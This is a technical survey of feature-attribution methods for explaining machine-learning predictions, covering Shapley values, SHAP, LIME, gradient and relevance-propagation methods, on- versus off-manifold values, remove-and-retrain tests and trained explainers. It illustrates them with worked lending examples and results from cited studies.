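EXPLAIN, which alters one feature and averages the results, is older than LIME; Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the approach in 2008. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that they knew of only one other method that could explain the predictions of any classifier, and it too altered one feature at a time.

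Measuring each feature's contribution by altering it alone can go badly wrong. Suppose a model accepts anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Altering either feature alone doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough. Both features therefore get a share of zero, although they are the only ones the model used.

The remedy is to consider every combination of features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. There are several ways to define "known", as Sarpong and Commey explain. The simplest fills in all the other features from a fixed reference input. The Shapley value of feature i, with n features in total and s features in S, is then

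φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value is therefore the average effect of revealing feature i, over all orders.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. It is the only formula that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members with identical effects get equal shares, a member with no effect gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

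### Two models, four queries

Take two models with two features each. Model A outputs 1 only if both features are 1. Model B outputs 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. The reference input is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (1, 1). Both models need the same four queries:

| Query | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be revealed in two orders. In model A, revealing x₁ first adds 0 and revealing it second adds 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same is true of x₂. In model B, revealing x₁ adds 0.7 in either order and revealing x₂ adds 0.3, so their Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.3. The calculation does not use the fact that model A is a logical rule and model B is a weighted sum.

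Changing one feature at a time would give each of model A's two features a share of 1, for a total of 2, although the output rose by only 1.

Different models can also have the same Shapley values. A model that outputs 1 if either feature is 1 gets (0.5, 0.5), as do model A and the plain average of the two features. A lender shown only these numbers could not tell whether an applicant needs both a good income and a guarantor, or just one of them. The values also depend on the reference. Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over all possible inputs instead of using a single reference, which gives each feature 1/8 under the "either" rule and 3/8 under model A.

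### Approximation by sampling

The number of combinations doubles with every feature. Two features need four queries, but 30 would need more than a billion. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the values by sampling. To find the share of debt, their algorithm:

1. picks a random order of the features and a random set of feature values y;
2. builds an application that takes debt and everything before it in the order from the real applicant, and the rest from y;
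3. builds a second application that is identical except that debt also comes from y;
4. runs the model on both and records the difference.

The average of many such differences approaches the Shapley value. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to put 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. In practice, about a thousand gave a reasonably small error. Štrumbelj and Kononenko ran the algorithm on eight kinds of classifier, including a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but one with 279 features could take more than an hour.

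*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values and several other attribution methods into one framework, called SHAP. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the fitted coefficients estimate Shapley values.

### Does the same procedure work equally well on each model?

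In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) measured faithfulness on six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air. The models were a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and a gradient-boosted set of trees. Kernel SHAP and LIME ran on all six without modification.

Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 for LIME and 4.7 for random features. Across the six models, the change ranged from 14.0 to 24.4 points for SHAP and from 3.5 to 7.2 for random features, so SHAP found features that mattered in every model. Deletion scores are not comparable between models, so these ranges can't be used to judge on which model SHAP was most faithful.

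Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for LIME in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They explained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets, and scored faithfulness from −1 to 1. On cases that all the models got right, LIME's average score ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 across groups of models with similar predictive performance, and Kernel SHAP's from 0.28 to 0.57. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME scored lower because they had set its neighbourhood very narrow. They also used 200 altered copies per case, while Balfaqih and Arief used 1,000. The two studies used different data and measures as well, so settings may not explain the whole gap. Still, a method whose procedure works unchanged on a new model may need different settings for it.

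Feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average value, scored highest in that study, with mean scores between 0.81 and 0.94. Pereira and colleagues point out that the metric works in much the same way, which probably inflates these scores. They did not separate the results by model family, so the study cannot show whether any method did worse on one family than on another.

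Two general methods can also appear to contradict each other. For one shipment, Balfaqih and Arief found that SHAP gave the quantity of goods a positive contribution in most models, while LIME gave it a negative weight. Both can be correct, because SHAP compares the shipment's quantity with the quantities in other shipments, whereas LIME's weight estimates the effect of a slight increase. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar conflict over a diabetes prediction, in which body mass index is evidence against diabetes according to SHAP and evidence for it according to Integrated Gradients.

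### What a method gains by looking inside

Kernel SHAP ran the model 10,000 times for each shipment it explained. To avoid running the model so many times, some researchers have trained networks that estimate the Shapley values in one step. Using the model's internals also reduces the number of queries. For model B, the weights alone give the Shapley values, 0.7 × (1 − 0) and 0.3 × (1 − 0). LinearSHAP uses this shortcut but works only on linear models, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees and works only on those.

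Gradient methods cover a wider range, but they need a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. If model A is a decision tree that outputs 1 only when both features exceed 0.5, small changes near (1, 1) don't affect its output, so both gradients are zero. A network that multiplies the two features gives the same outputs on the four binary inputs, but both its gradients at (1, 1) are 1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for both models. Gradients describe how a model behaves very close to the input, and for decision trees and random forests they are nearly always zero.

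Gradient methods need access to a network's internals, but one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel at once. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how long several methods took per image. A plain gradient map took 32 milliseconds and Grad-CAM took 27. LIME took about 1.5 seconds, and occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and queries the model at each position, took 11 seconds.

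Layer-wise relevance propagation requires more of the architecture. It starts with the model's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) states the method's two assumptions, that the model consists of layers and that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. The division is easy in a layer like model B, where 0.7 of the output came from one input and 0.3 from the other, but every other type of layer needs its own rule.

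Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, required new rules. Their attention layers multiply attention weights by the content those weights select, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation layers as places where total relevance was not preserved. It treats the attention weights as constants, which restores the total but ignores an input's effect on those weights. A later method, AttnLRP, divides relevance between the weights and the content. It also adds a rule for the softmax step that produces the weights, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes. Linear layers need no change, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

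This work continues because designers keep inventing new kinds of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes writing rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, which would cover any network built from those operations without further work. This would make relevance propagation much more portable across neural networks, but it still would not run on a model that the lender can only query.

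Grad-CAM needs a layer whose activations form a map of the image. If Aₖ is the map for pattern k and F is the score of the predicted class, then

αₖ = the average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all positions

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

*Grad-CAM* (2016) presents its method as suitable for any convolutional network without retraining. The method uses the network's spatial feature maps, which a vision transformer does not produce ready-made. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector. The original design adds another vector, the class token, and computes the prediction from it. To apply Grad-CAM, Nishankar and colleagues removed the class token and arranged the patch vectors in a grid. They also had to take these vectors from an earlier point in the network, because the final patch vectors do not affect the prediction and so have no gradient.

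### Rankings of methods across architectures

Nishankar and colleagues then tested whether the best methods for one architecture are the best for another. They ran 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven transformers of varied design, using the same 1,000 photographs. Two of the methods could run on only one of the transformers. Attention rollout needs a class token, which the other six lack, and the published AttnLRP rules do not cover their forms of attention.

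One score, which they kept only for comparison with earlier work, was the proportion of images in which the heatmap's highest point fell inside a box around the object. A random point would score about 0.61. Some of the results were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
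| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The ranking held only weakly across architectures. The average rank correlation between two architectures was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. This is partly because eight methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so small differences decided their order. But near-ties cannot explain Grad-CAM's fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Grad-CAM also fell from 0.58 to 0.27 on the stricter score that Nishankar and colleagues treat as their main measure of location, the share of the heatmap within the object's exact outline. A random heatmap would score 0.18.

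The networks' architectures plausibly explain the failures. EfficientViT uses attention that spreads information across the whole image, so a position in its final map no longer corresponds closely to a place in the photograph. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch influences every other, as in ViT-B/16. Tiny changes to an image then produce very different heatmaps. The networks also range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so design alone may not account for the exact size of any drop in the benchmark.

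Methods that only query the model also scored better on some networks than on others. Occlusion, for example, scored 0.95 on ResNet-50 but 0.66 on MaxViT-S. Still, three such methods, LIME, occlusion and RISE, stayed above the random level on all eight networks, which neither version of Grad-CAM did.

As with the wildlife photographs, a heatmap that highlights the object is not necessarily faithful. Nishankar and colleagues included two measures of faithfulness, but one could not distinguish the methods, and the differences on the other were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benchmark is therefore good reason not to assume that a method proven on convolutional networks will locate objects equally well on transformers, but it does not show whether the most faithful method also differs between the two.

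## Unfamiliar inputs that the explanation method creates

SHAP, LIME and occlusion, like EXPLAIN, create unfamiliar inputs even when the input they explain is ordinary. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this with handwritten digits. To find what a group of pixels contributes, the usual calculation keeps those pixels and takes all the others from a randomly chosen digit, which produces a mix of two digits that nobody would write.

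Such splicing is safe only when the features are independent, which they rarely are. Frye and colleagues call the region where real inputs lie the data manifold. They describe Shapley values that depend on spliced copies as off-manifold. On-manifold values instead fill in the missing features from real cases that share the known ones. Other authors call off-manifold values interventional and on-manifold values conditional.

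### Two formulas with the same predictions

Suppose the lender's records contain the same income figure twice, so that x₂ always equals x₁. The figures give the distance from the average income, which puts the average applicant at (0, 0). The lender's model is

f(x₁, x₂) = 11x₁ − 10x₂

and it outputs 1 for an applicant at (1, 1). The off-manifold calculation replaces an unknown feature with its reference value, 0. The on-manifold calculation uses the data: if x₁ is 1, then x₂ must be 1 as well.

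| Known features | Off-manifold output | On-manifold output |
|---|---|---|
| None | f(0, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | f(1, 0) = 11 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| x₂ | f(0, 1) = −10 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | f(1, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 1 |

Off the manifold, in either order, revealing x₁ adds 11 and revealing x₂ subtracts 10, so the Shapley values are 11 and −10. On the manifold, whichever feature is revealed first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so both values are 0.5.

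Now suppose the lender simplifies the model to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Predictions for real applicants don't change. The off-manifold values become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the on-manifold values stay at 0.5 each, even though the new model never uses x₂.

All of these numbers are correct. The values 11 and −10 describe the first formula, including its output at (1, 0), an input no applicant will ever have. The values of 0.5 reflect that either feature alone is enough to predict the output.

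Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use a similar example in which the data lie on the diagonal of a square and the functions are constant within each cell of a grid. Changing a function only in cells that the diagonal misses can alter its off-manifold Shapley values without altering any prediction on the data. They call an explanation informative if the functions consistent with it are less able to fit random labels than the full set of functions the model might have been. Off-manifold values fail this test here, so an auditor who receives them learns nothing, in this sense, about how the model treats other real cases. They also prove that, even when the data fill the whole space, SHAP is uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is a decision tree of some unknown depth. It becomes informative, given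 enough data points, once the depth has a limit.

### Explaining the formula or its behaviour on real cases

Sarpong and Commey name the main opponents in the disagreement over which values to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend off-manifold values for almost every purpose, because conditioning on the data confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend the opposite for risk management, because splicing evaluates the model where no data lie and can give implausibly large values to correlated features, as it did with 11 and −10. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both.

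Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A refused applicant wants to know what would change this particular model's decision. To imitate such applicants, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on real loans, ranked each borrower's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The off-manifold ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was close to inevitable, since in a linear model the off-manifold value of feature i is

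φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average.

A biologist may care more about the disease than about the model. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model of a kind that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The on-manifold ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigns importance to genes that the model doesn't use.

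They also explained a model of mortality that did not use body mass index. The on-manifold values still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features the model did use. This could help show that a lender's model tracks a sensitive attribute the lender left out, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one could also check the correlations directly.

In the worked example, off-manifold values are more faithful to the model, because the on-manifold method wrongly gives a value of 0.5 to a feature that the model never uses. But this argument is strongest for linear models, whose output at (1, 0) follows from the same weights as their output for real applicants. A neural network has not been trained on examples like (1, 0), so its output there may have little to do with its output for real applicants.

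The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. On-manifold values made them more confident, which is a risk if the confidence is unearned. The version participants found clearest fills in each missing feature separately, which breaks every correlation in the data.

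### Keeping the copies realistic

Frye and colleagues argue for on-manifold values with a test in which the right answer is known. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found these odd cases with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give its five largest values to the first five features.

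The off-manifold explanations failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The on-manifold explanations were wrong far less often. The off-manifold explanations failed because splicing a case built on 0 with a case built on 1 creates an outlier. The detector may well have been right about these copies, but the explanation then compares a real outlier with artificial ones instead of with normal cases.

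On-manifold values are harder to calculate because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. Frye and colleagues tried two solutions. The first is a generative network trained to fill in missing features realistically. The second is a surrogate, a network that receives only some of the features and is trained to predict the target model's output directly. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0448 with splicing, 0.0257 with the generative network and 0.0121 with the surrogate.

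The surrogate is more accurate than the generative network, but each new model needs its own surrogate, while one generative network can serve every model trained on the same data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) also objects that the surrogate is even harder to train than the model it is meant to explain.

Two of these three researchers, Blöbaum and Minorics, had earlier argued for off-manifold values, and their method, ManifoldShap, is a compromise. It splices features as usual but ignores any copy that falls outside a region Z where data are reasonably common:

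v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

Here "do" means that the calculation sets the known features directly, without adjusting the others to match. A separate classifier, trained to recognise realistic inputs, can identify which copies lie in Z.

Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on a function that used only x₁, with a correlation of 0.85 between x₁ and x₂. Off-manifold Shapley values always ranked x₁ first. ManifoldShap ranked x₂ first for 4% of the test points, and on-manifold values did so for more than 30%. They then changed the function only outside a region that contains about 99.9% of the data. Off-manifold values now ranked x₂ first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. The sensitivity of off-manifold values to such changes is a problem for audits, because someone can build a model that looks harmless when it is queried outside the region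 where the data lies.

ManifoldShap's values depend on the choice of Z. If Z includes nearly everything, they are off-manifold values again. If the data occupy only a thin slice of the space, they move towards on-manifold values. In the worked example, a narrow band around the line x₂ = x₁ would leave only copies in which the two features are almost equal, and x₂ would again get nearly half the credit from a model that never uses it. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy suffers most in such cases.

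Another way to combine the two positions is to report both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to the dependence between features. When the model's output is just x₁, the 0.5 for x₂ should fall entirely in the part due to dependence. A reader could then see both that the model ignores x₂ and that x₂ carries the same information as x₁.

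LIME, occlusion and RISE share this problem with Shapley values. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, adapt these three methods by giving each altered image an inlier score. The score is 1 if the image resembles a known class at least as closely as the original photograph does, and 0 if it resembles one no more closely than a plain grey square does. They multiply the model's output by this score, so that confident outputs for strange images count for less. But the score comes from a network trained on the original data, which a lender that can only query a vendor's model does not have. Remedies of this kind therefore give up some of the portability that made black-box methods attractive.

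### How random initial weights affect an explanation

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when replacing features changes a single trained model's output, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. They think the usual complaint about unrealistic copies of an input is too weak. That complaint is that when accuracy falls after a deletion, we cannot tell whether the model lacked information or the input was merely strange. They think it is better to ask where the model's response to the altered input came from.

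Their example is a network trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To find the importance of "awful", an explanation method replaces it with a placeholder and measures how far the network's confidence falls. The training data never contained the placeholder alone, so the network could not have learned a response to it. Its response depends on its random initial weights and its prior, the tendencies its design gives it before it sees any data. Suppose two networks both call "awful" negative with probability 0.95, but respond to the placeholder with 0.50 and 0.90. The importance of "awful" is then 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

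Most people expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation socially misaligned if it conveys something else, and they argue that explanations from unfamiliar copies of an input are misaligned. The same applies to sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which also depend on deletions.

Hase and colleagues make the altered copies familiar by training the model on them. For every text in a training batch, they add a second version with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. If the training works well, the model's output for a fragment should be the probability of each label given the remaining words. On-manifold Shapley values are calculated from the same probabilities if the model predicts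 as well as the data allow. Hase and colleagues do not claim that the training removes all influence of the initial weights, and it cannot help explain a model already trained without it. Craven's objection to specially trained networks also applies.

### Five ways to remove a word

A network for text has no natural way to receive a missing word, so every deletion test has to choose one. Hase and colleagues compared five:

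| Method | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with attention to the removed words switched off |
| Placeholder | A special symbol in place of each removed word |
| Slicing out | A shorter text without the removed words |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros in place of each removed word |
| Marginalising | Several texts whose gaps a language model has filled with likely words |

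The researchers trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa networks on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured how often the networks still gave the right answer. The attention mask and the placeholder did best. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero vectors than with the placeholder. Marginalising, which ought to produce the most natural texts, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

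The last result shows a limit of the test. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the altered texts are to the network. But a fluent replacement word can also lower accuracy by adding evidence for the wrong label, so low accuracy does not prove that the texts were unfamiliar.

For networks that had trained on fragments, the choice made little difference. Their accuracy on reduced texts was up to 22.9 points higher than that of ordinary networks, and the gaps between the methods almost disappeared. (This comparison left out marginalising, which is too slow to use in training.)

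But faithfulness scores often got much worse. One search method in the study tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its comprehensiveness score fell from 55.8 for ordinary networks to 31.6 for networks trained on fragments. As with the random attributions on unfamiliar reviews, a good part of the higher score probably measured how erratically the ordinary networks respond to deletions, so the lower score does not mean that networks trained on fragments are harder to explain. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary networks because they seem easier to explain.

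Random search is also a hard baseline for other methods to beat. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only a more systematic search, which starts from ten random sets and accepts changes that improve the score, consistently did better than random search. Both searches optimise the quantity that the test measures, so their success does not show that they would do well on a different test of faithfulness.

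### Removing features and retraining

Another remedy leaves the target model unchanged and trains new models for the test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the attribution method must have found pixels that matter. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way.

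The test requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal and repeated each run three times, which makes 120 rounds of training. The paper did not run the test on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, because it would have taken too much computation.

A deeper objection is that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions, as the 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures how important features are for accuracy, not for any specific prediction.

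If the lender's model in the worked example is x₁ alone, a perfect attribution ranks x₁ first. ROAR removes x₁ and trains a new model, which uses x₂ and is just as accurate as the original, so the perfect attribution appears worthless. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* suggests that something similar may have happened in its own data, where combinations of other variables could have replaced most of the predictors. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) concludes more generally that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the model or the explanation.

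An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this reading. They used ten yes-or-no features of people's drug use to predict whether each person had taken LSD, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature closely matched its on-manifold Shapley value for one fixed forest. Retraining and conditioning both measure how much information a feature carries about the outcome, which can be a lot even if the model doesn't use the feature.

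Rawal and colleagues neither retrain the target model nor alter its inputs. They argue that an explanation's score should not change when the model's behaviour changes only off the manifold. Their measure, AXE, tests how well an explanation's highest-ranked features alone predict the model's outputs on real data. This satisfies their principle, but like ROAR, AXE can fail to distinguish the features a model uses from features correlated with them. In the lender's records, x₂ perfectly predicts the output of the model x₁, so an explanation that names only x₂ would score as well as the correct one.

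## Trained explainers on unseen instances, datasets and models

Kernel SHAP computes every explanation from scratch, so a lender explaining two nearly identical refusals has to run thousands of queries for each. Amortisation avoids this repetition by training a second network, the explainer, on many cases. The explainer can then explain the decision on a new applicant in one pass, usually without querying the lender's model. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is shared across all later explanations.

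The saving is useful only if the explainer is right about cases outside its training data. Researchers have tested this on new instances from the same data, new datasets and new target models, which are the hardest case.

### What the explainer learns, and what it costs

The most direct approach is to explain many inputs with a slow method and train a network to reproduce the results. If M(x) is the slow method's explanation of input x, and φ(x; θ) is the output of an explainer with parameters θ, the training loss is

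loss(θ) = Σ ‖φ(x; θ) − M(x)‖²

Training minimises the squared differences between the two sets of shares, summed over all features and training inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) uses this loss with rough Shapley estimates based on only 12 random orders of the features. Such estimates can be enough because their random errors tend to cancel out over many inputs.

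FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, developed for tables and images, needs no ready-made explanations. Its loss is

loss(θ) = average of [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x; θ)]²

where the sum runs over the features i in S, and the average is over training inputs and random sets S. As before, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The bracket compares the actual effect of revealing S with the effect that the explainer's shares imply. If the shares must add up to the total change in output, and the sets are drawn with the right probabilities, the loss is lowest when the shares are the Shapley values.

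The earlier model outputs 1 only if both its features are 1. Revealing either feature alone has no effect, and the two shares must add up to 1. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give squared errors of 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give an average of 0.25, the lowest possible. The explainer can therefore learn the Shapley values without anyone having calculated them.

Amortisation is mainly a way to speed up slow methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. Kernel SHAP needed no training but took 454 minutes to explain the same number, so FastSHAP is faster overall after about 1,500 images. Grad-CAM took only 0.38 minutes, so FastSHAP would have to explain about two million images before it made up for its training time.

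Jethani and colleagues prove that an explainer with the lowest possible loss gives exact Shapley values, but the proof covers only inputs from the training distribution. If nobody like the applicant who made four million could appear in the explainer's training data, the explainer can return any values for that applicant without raising its loss.

### New instances from the same data

For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used census records, bank marketing data, company accounts and news articles, and held back a tenth of each dataset for testing. They obtained the correct values by running Kernel SHAP until its estimates converged. On three of the four datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 queries per case to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass. The best sampling method needed between 200 and 500.

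Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images, so the researchers measured how a classifier's accuracy changed as they removed or revealed the highest-ranked regions. They trained this classifier on partly hidden images, which makes the altered images closer to its training data. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP did better than a matching version of Kernel SHAP when regions were removed (0.42 against 0.54, where lower is better) but worse when they were revealed (0.78 against 0.86, where higher is better).

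Graphs raise the same issue of cost. A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule, and an explanation picks out the links that mattered. An earlier method, GNNExplainer, fits a separate set of weights for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced it with PGExplainer, a single small network that reads the target model's internal representations of the two items at either end of a link and estimates whether the link matters. During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs Gₛ according to these estimates, and its loss is

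loss = −Σ P(c | G) log P(c | Gₛ)

summed over the classes c, the training graphs G and the sampled subgraphs. The loss is low when the target model makes the same prediction from the subgraph as from the full graph. An added penalty keeps the subgraph small, since otherwise the best choice would be to keep every link.

PGExplainer explains a new graph with E links in a number of steps proportional to E. GNNExplainer takes T times as many, where T is the number of rounds of fitting. In the experiments, PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster, not counting its training time.

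Luo and colleagues also trained PGExplainer on between one and 30 instances and tested it on others from the same dataset. It did fairly well with only a few training instances and identified the right links more accurately with more. But the test instances closely resembled the training ones. One dataset contained 80 copies of the same house-shaped pattern attached to a random graph, and the links of the house always counted as the correct explanation. An explainer that had only learned to recognise houses would score well, even if the target model relied on something else.

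### A new dataset, without access to the model

FastSHAP and PGExplainer have to be retrained for each new dataset and model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained one explainer to work on small tables of any kind. It receives only a table of inputs and the target model's prediction for each row, without weights, gradients, answers to new queries, true labels or example explanations. A consumer group that had a lender's past applications and the resulting probabilities, but no access to the model, could use it.

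All of its training data are synthetic. Each training task starts with a random diagram of causes and effects, which generates a table. A small neural network learns to make predictions from the table, and standard software calculates the SHAP values of those predictions. ExplainerPFN then receives the table and the predictions. It divides the possible values of each share into intervals and gives each interval a probability. Its loss is

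loss = −Σ log p(the interval that contains the correct share)

summed over all rows and features, so it is penalised heavily for giving the correct interval a low probability. The final estimate is the average under these probabilities, adjusted so that the shares in each row add up to the difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction.

The test used 11 real datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. On each one, Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained a random forest and a small neural network, and measured the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the exact SHAP values. For comparison, they gave TabPFN, the general-purpose table model on which ExplainerPFN is based, ten correct explanations from the target model and had it predict the rest. The correlations were:

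| Dataset | Features | ExplainerPFN, random forest | TabPFN with ten explanations, random forest | ExplainerPFN, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Heart disease | 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Contraception | 5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Annealing | 6 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
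| Abalone | 7 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| German credit | 7 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Flags | 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

ExplainerPFN's average score was 0.44 for the random forests and 0.39 for the neural networks. It saw only neural networks in training, so the unfamiliar model family does not seem to have lowered its score. The number of features mattered much more, and its rank correlation with the score was −0.83. Features in the synthetic tables are less correlated on average than those in real tables, and their values are less skewed, which may explain why ExplainerPFN did better on synthetic tests.

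An explanation can contain errors that matter to an applicant even when the correlation is fairly high. On the hepatitis data, the correlation for the random forest was 0.64, but ExplainerPFN and SHAP agreed on the most important feature in only 28% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among four features. On the banknote data, they agreed in 64% of cases.

### Same predictions, different reasons

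ExplainerPFN has no access to the model, so it cannot tell apart two models that make the same predictions for different reasons. The duplicated income column from the previous section is an example. If one lender's model is f = x₁ and another's is f = x₂, their tables of inputs and predictions are identical, so ExplainerPFN must give the same explanation for both. But the off-manifold Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. A single query at (1, 0) would distinguish the models, since they output 1 and 0 there, but ExplainerPFN cannot query them.

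Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this. They say that ExplainerPFN estimates the most plausible attribution given the data and the models used to train it, and they adopt Chen and colleagues' distinction between explanations that are true to the model and explanations that are true to the data. This is a good answer in principle, because the on-manifold values are the same for both lenders, (0.5, 0.5).

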